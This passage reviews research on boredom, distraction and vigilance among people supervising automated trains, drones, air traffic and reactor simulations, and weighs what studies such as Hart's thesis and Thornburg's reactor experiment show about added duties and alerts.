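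Naumann and Brandenburger propose a more radical change, taking the driver out of the cab. At the next grade of automation, GoA3, trains would run without a driver on board, and a "train operator" in a control room would step in when the automation reached its limits, either diagnosing the fault or driving the train remotely. Between calls, the operator would plan, communicate and monitor traffic across an area, so real work would fill the quiet periods. The researchers have built a prototype workstation. The drawback is that an operator who receives a call may not have been following the train and has to work out what has happened to it, whereas a driver in the cab has at least been watching the journey.

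## Evidence from control rooms and drone supervision

An operator in a control room may watch several automated processes for hours between events that need a response. Drone crews also wait through long shifts. The 2012 MIT News article *Driving drones can be a drag* describes shifts of up to 12 hours on the Predator, an armed US Air Force drone, mostly spent watching and waiting. Unlike drivers, these supervisors can often look away for a minute without harm, and they usually have colleagues, phones and other screens within reach. Many therefore find their own secondary activity.

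Employers have mostly tried to remove secondary activity. In 1981, after accidents linked to distraction, the US aviation regulator introduced a rule to keep cockpits "sterile", meaning free of anything unrelated to the flight. *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations* (Thornburg, Peterse and Liu) reports that control rooms generally work on the same assumption, that unrelated activity distracts operators.

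### Four hours with almost nothing to do

For a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) tested 30 people in groups of three. For four hours, each person supervised a separate simulated team of three aircraft and a boat. An automated planner sent the vehicles to search for targets and track them. The supervisor had to identify each target, approve attacks on hostile ones and review the planner's schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. Participants could talk, read, eat, and use their phones and the internet. The highest scorer won a $250 gift card.

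The required work took up less than 2% of the time, but people were busy with the system for 11.4% of it on average. They asked for extra schedules, sent vehicles to more places and revised the labels on targets. All three groups were about equally busy, so the experiment could not show how performance changes with workload. It does show that people with little to do may look for extra work within the task as well as for entertainment.

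They still spent only 34% of the time watching or operating the system without doing anything else. For another 22% they watched while doing something else, such as eating or talking, and for the remaining 44% they did not watch at all. Undivided attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports that reaction times "generally decreased" over the four hours, as did directed attention. Taken literally, this means people responded faster while paying less attention, perhaps because they had more practice.

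In Hart's analysis, people with more required work were slower to answer questions and to respond to search requests. Hart suggests that low demand had shrunk their mental capacity, as the malleable-resources account predicts, but on that account the people with more to do should have been faster. The link may also be partly an artefact, because anyone who took longer over each required task counted as having more required work.

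### Whether distraction helped the best performers

The experiment became known for the finding that people performed better "with a little distraction", as MIT News put it. MIT News also reported that the next-best performers after the winner were distracted about 30% of the time. Mary Cummings, who led the research, suggested that occasional busywork or distraction might help keep operators engaged. The journal paper concludes more cautiously that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently.

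Published figures differ on how much of the time the runner-up was distracted. The figure is 37% in Hart's thesis, almost one-third in the journal paper, and 45% in a later paper from the same laboratory. In Hart's table, 45% is the share of time the runner-up was fully attentive. The table below uses Hart's figures.

| Participants | Full attention | Watching while doing something else | Not watching |
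|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scorer | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| Runner-up | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Top eight (average) | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| All 30 (average) | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| Weakest group at destroying hostile targets (average) | 24% | 20% | 56% |

Participants who were distracted for a third of the time were less distracted than average in this experiment. The top eight were slightly less distracted than the participants as a whole, and the weakest group was more distracted. Across all 30 people, those who gave the system more undivided attention tended to score higher, although this link narrowly missed statistical significance.

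People also chose how distracted to be, so even a strong link between distraction and high scores would not show that distraction caused the high scores. People who had mastered the system might have felt freer to read than those who were struggling. The ranking was also based on how quickly people found up to four targets and destroyed up to two hostile ones, so a well-timed glance could have made a large difference to someone's rank.

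The runner-up spent about two hours debating politics with another participant, but looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour. His debating partner used the pauses to look at a personal laptop and did not reach the top eight. A third person in the room ignored the debate, read a book some of the time and came eighth. The most likely difference between the runner-up and his partner is how often he checked the system, so distraction is a poor explanation for his score.

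Those checks came about every 86 seconds on average. That can be enough when a target stays available for a long time, but the strategy would not work for a Level 2 driver, whose car covers nearly three kilometres in that time at 120 km/h.

In Hart's results on busywork, people who interacted more with the system found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles were worse at tracking. Each additional percentage point of busy time was associated with a drop of about 0.64 percentage points in the share of time that targets were tracked, apparently because the extra instructions interrupted the planner. These results are also correlations, but they suggest that bored supervisors left to make work for themselves may interfere with automation that is doing well.

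### Alerts that prompt people to look back

If frequent checks explain the runner-up's performance, a system could prompt everyone to make them. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested this in 2012 with nine MIT students, as reported in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Each student supervised the simulated vehicles for two four-hour sessions on different days, one with alerts and one without. Each alert was four doorbell-like chimes played through wireless headphones. The time between alerts lengthened and shortened in a fixed cycle, regardless of what the student was doing. The alerts required no response, so the experiment tested a reminder rather than a secondary task.

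The alerts did not significantly change the students' scores or how they divided their attention, and average scores were somewhat lower with the alerts. The students had little need of reminders, since they gave the system their full attention 64% of the time and were distracted only 12% of the time, even though they had books, laptops and snacks with them. Most also scored low on a boredom-proneness questionnaire. Some found the chimes confusing because they were already working with the system when they heard them.

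Only the most distracted student paid significantly more attention when the chimes were more frequent. He scored lower with the alerts than without them, but the group average was lower by a larger margin, so he was above average with the alerts and below average without them. The session with alerts was also his first, so he had less practice. Mkrtchyan and colleagues take his better relative score as a sign that alerts could help distractible people, and they recommend repeating the experiment with people who have trouble staying attentive. That would be a much better test than one student picked out afterwards.

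### Phones and books before a reactor alarm

Thornburg and colleagues decided in advance who would have distractions, so their experiment is better evidence than Hart's on whether distractions help. In 2012, they had 36 people with no nuclear experience each monitor a simulated reactor for four hours, sitting in groups of three. Half could use the internet, phones, laptops and books, while the other half had access to nothing unrelated to the job.

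An alarm sounded after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours. Participants then had to find the right procedure in a binder and work through it, which the researchers expected to take about 20 minutes. This is very different from taking the wheel of a car, because the supervisor has to diagnose a problem and follow many steps correctly. Each cell in the table covers six people.

| When the alarm sounded | Cleared it, sterile setting | Cleared it, distractions available |
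|---|---|---|
| After 1.5 hours | 6 | 5 |
| After 2.5 hours | 5 | 2 |
| After 3.5 hours | 3 | 1 |

In the sterile setting, 14 of the 18 people cleared the alarm, compared with 8 of the 18 who had distractions. The difference was barely statistically significant. Those who succeeded took an average of 41 minutes in the sterile setting and 68 minutes with distractions, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

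The gap between the two settings looks wider for the later alarms, but with six people in each cell this could easily be chance. The table makes the harm from long monitoring look greater than it was, because the session ended after four hours. People with the latest alarm had only 30 minutes to clear it, while those with the earliest had two and a half hours. Both settings had the same time limits, so this does not bias the comparison between them.

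Everyone, including those in the sterile setting, copied readings from the main display and rated their boredom every 30 minutes, and answered a question from a simulated supervisor every 20 minutes. They could also practise on a small part of a reactor shown on a second screen. The experiment therefore compared light job-related duties with the same duties plus free access to entertainment. It is good evidence against allowing phones and the internet in a control room, but it cannot show whether the light duties helped, because everyone had them.

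It is also unclear how the distractions did harm. On average, participants spent about 44% of the time looking at something unrelated to the task, and those in the sterile setting often looked around the laboratory. How much people had watched the reactor before the alarm did not reliably predict how well they responded to the alarm. Perhaps they found it harder to stop thinking about a book or a website than about the laboratory, or they went back to their phones during the long procedure. Short training and confusingly written procedures also made the results more variable.

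In *Investigating Mental Workload Changes in a Long Duration Supervisory Control Task* (2015), Boyer, Cummings and colleagues studied a similar jump in workload, using light sensors on the head to track blood flow in the brain. After a long dull period, the least engaged people did worse in a simulated missile defence task. This supports the claim that disengagement leaves supervisors unprepared, but the study aimed to detect disengagement, not to test a remedy for it.

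### Duties that make people look at the display

Supervisors may fill idle minutes with a phone or with a small duty on the main display, but only the duty brings their eyes back to the system. The best evidence for such a duty is a 2012 air traffic experiment by Pop and colleagues, which Mishler and Chen cite. People monitored simulated traffic for failures of the technology that keeps aircraft apart, and clicking on each new aircraft removed the vigilance decrement.

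The benefit appeared only after extended practice. Sixteen undergraduates trained on the simulator for six weeks, then monitored traffic in sessions over another four. If clicking had worked simply by being stimulating, it should have helped most when it was new. More likely, it took up attention at first, then became an easy habit that still made people look at the traffic. A short trial of such a duty could therefore miss its benefit.

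A general-knowledge quiz can rouse a supervisor, but it gives them no reason to look at the display, whereas nobody can click on an aircraft without finding it first. Suppose a duty makes the supervisor look at the relevant part of the display every T seconds, and a failure that starts at a random moment stays visible for w seconds. The chance that at least one of these looks falls while the failure is visible is

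P(look) = w / T, up to a maximum of 1.

If the duty requires a look every two minutes, a failure visible for 30 seconds would coincide with a look a quarter of the time, and one visible for two minutes or more always would. These figures are upper limits on what the duty's own looks can catch, because a supervisor can look at a failure without noticing it. A quiz adds no such looks, so it can help only by making the supervisor more alert during the looks they already take.

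The duty also has to direct attention to the right place. Mishler and Chen's roadside questions may have failed because they drew attention away from the oncoming lane. Clicking on new arrivals could similarly draw attention away from failures involving aircraft that entered long before. The duty could also become a habit, as train drivers can operate a vigilance device while drifting into light sleep. Finding a new aircraft takes more than repeating a movement, but if the system highlighted each arrival, supervisors could simply click on whatever flashed.

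A duty may help more if it has a real effect. In *Vigilance and Automation*, an article on monitoring drones, Wohleber (2019) describes the psychologist Peter Hancock's view that the vigilance decrement comes from laboratory displays that bore people and leave them with no sense of control. Joel Warm and colleagues instead expected automation to make the decrement more likely, however good the display, because automation turns operators into monitors. Wohleber also cites a 2007 experiment by Parsons and colleagues in which the decrement disappeared when people acted on each threat they detected. This favours Hancock's view, but because the action came after the detection, it could have given people a reason to look but could not have prompted them to look at a particular moment.

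Questions about the traffic are another way to direct attention to the display. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, had eight university staff and students supervise a simulated air traffic system that ran by itself. About every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar screen, and they had 30 seconds to answer. Some sets of questions were mainly about what was on the screen, such as whether an aircraft was a heavy type. Others required more thought, for example about whether one aircraft would need to overtake another to avoid a conflict. After 7 or 29 minutes, an alarm sounded and the participants had to direct the traffic by hand.

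The more demanding questions reduced the jump in workload when the automation failed, especially after the longer wait. Participants did not control the traffic any better with them, and no aircraft came too close together with either set of questions. Every session included questions, so the experiment cannot show whether asking them was better than asking none. Because of the alarm, participants also did not have to notice the failure themselves, the task that looking at the display should help most. Kim and colleagues conclude that the questions may be too distracting for working controllers and would probably be more useful in training.

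### Other trials of added tasks

Few other researchers have added a task to this kind of monitoring, and they have done so only in simulators or laboratories. The most favourable result comes from a 2007 experiment by St. John and Risser, which *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011) describes in detail. For 45 minutes, people watched for a truck symbol that was slightly larger than the others. Whenever they missed one, they heard either a ringtone or a string of three or four digits that they had to rearrange in their heads.

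Both the ringtone and the digits cut misses by about 30%, and they helped most the people whose performance had declined most without them. The ringtone worked as well as the digit tasks, so the benefit does not seem to have come from mental effort. Digits that coincided with a truck made people more likely to miss it. Participants may have realized that a sound meant they had just missed something, in which case part of the benefit came from feedback on their performance. A real control room could not provide that feedback, because a system that could detect the problems an operator had missed would not need the operator to find them.

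French and colleagues tried a more practical version with 16 staff at a US Air Force base, who watched two simulated video feeds of street junctions for 11 kinds of suspicious behaviour. The ringtone or digits came at scheduled times instead of after a miss. Neither improved detection compared with a session without them. Carretta and French (2012), in *Combating Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*, also found no benefit from a scheduled mental task.

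Timing may explain the difference. In 2009, St. John and Risser gave 18 people a demanding secondary task, either at random times or when their eye movements, head movements and EEG suggested that they had stopped paying attention. People missed 17% fewer targets when the task followed signs of inattention. This is consistent with saving an activity until it is needed, and could explain why chimes on a fixed cycle did so little for attentive students. But performance still declined over the session with both schedules. The Air Force experiments also used more realistic scenes and much rarer targets, so timing was not the only difference.

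The US Army has tested an added task in a drone simulator. Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, had 22 soldiers watch a map for threats and other changes for four hours on each of two days. Half of each session was quiet, with four events a minute, and half was busy, with 19. On the first day, accuracy in the quiet period fell from about 92% in the first 15 minutes to 80% after half an hour, but it stayed at around 91% in the busy period. That pattern fits underload better than depletion, although accuracy also declined in the busy period on the second day.

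On the second day, some soldiers also had to keep the drone's payload pointed at a target by hand. Others had five minutes of bright light before each two-hour period, and a control group had neither. Neither remedy produced a statistically significant benefit. The pandemic had cut the trial short, leaving usable results from two groups of five and one of ten, and Kelley and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. Manual tracking was also a poor example of light activity, because it was continuous and drew the soldiers' eyes away from the map. An occasional spoken question would have been a fairer test. Even four events a minute is far busier than many real drone shifts.
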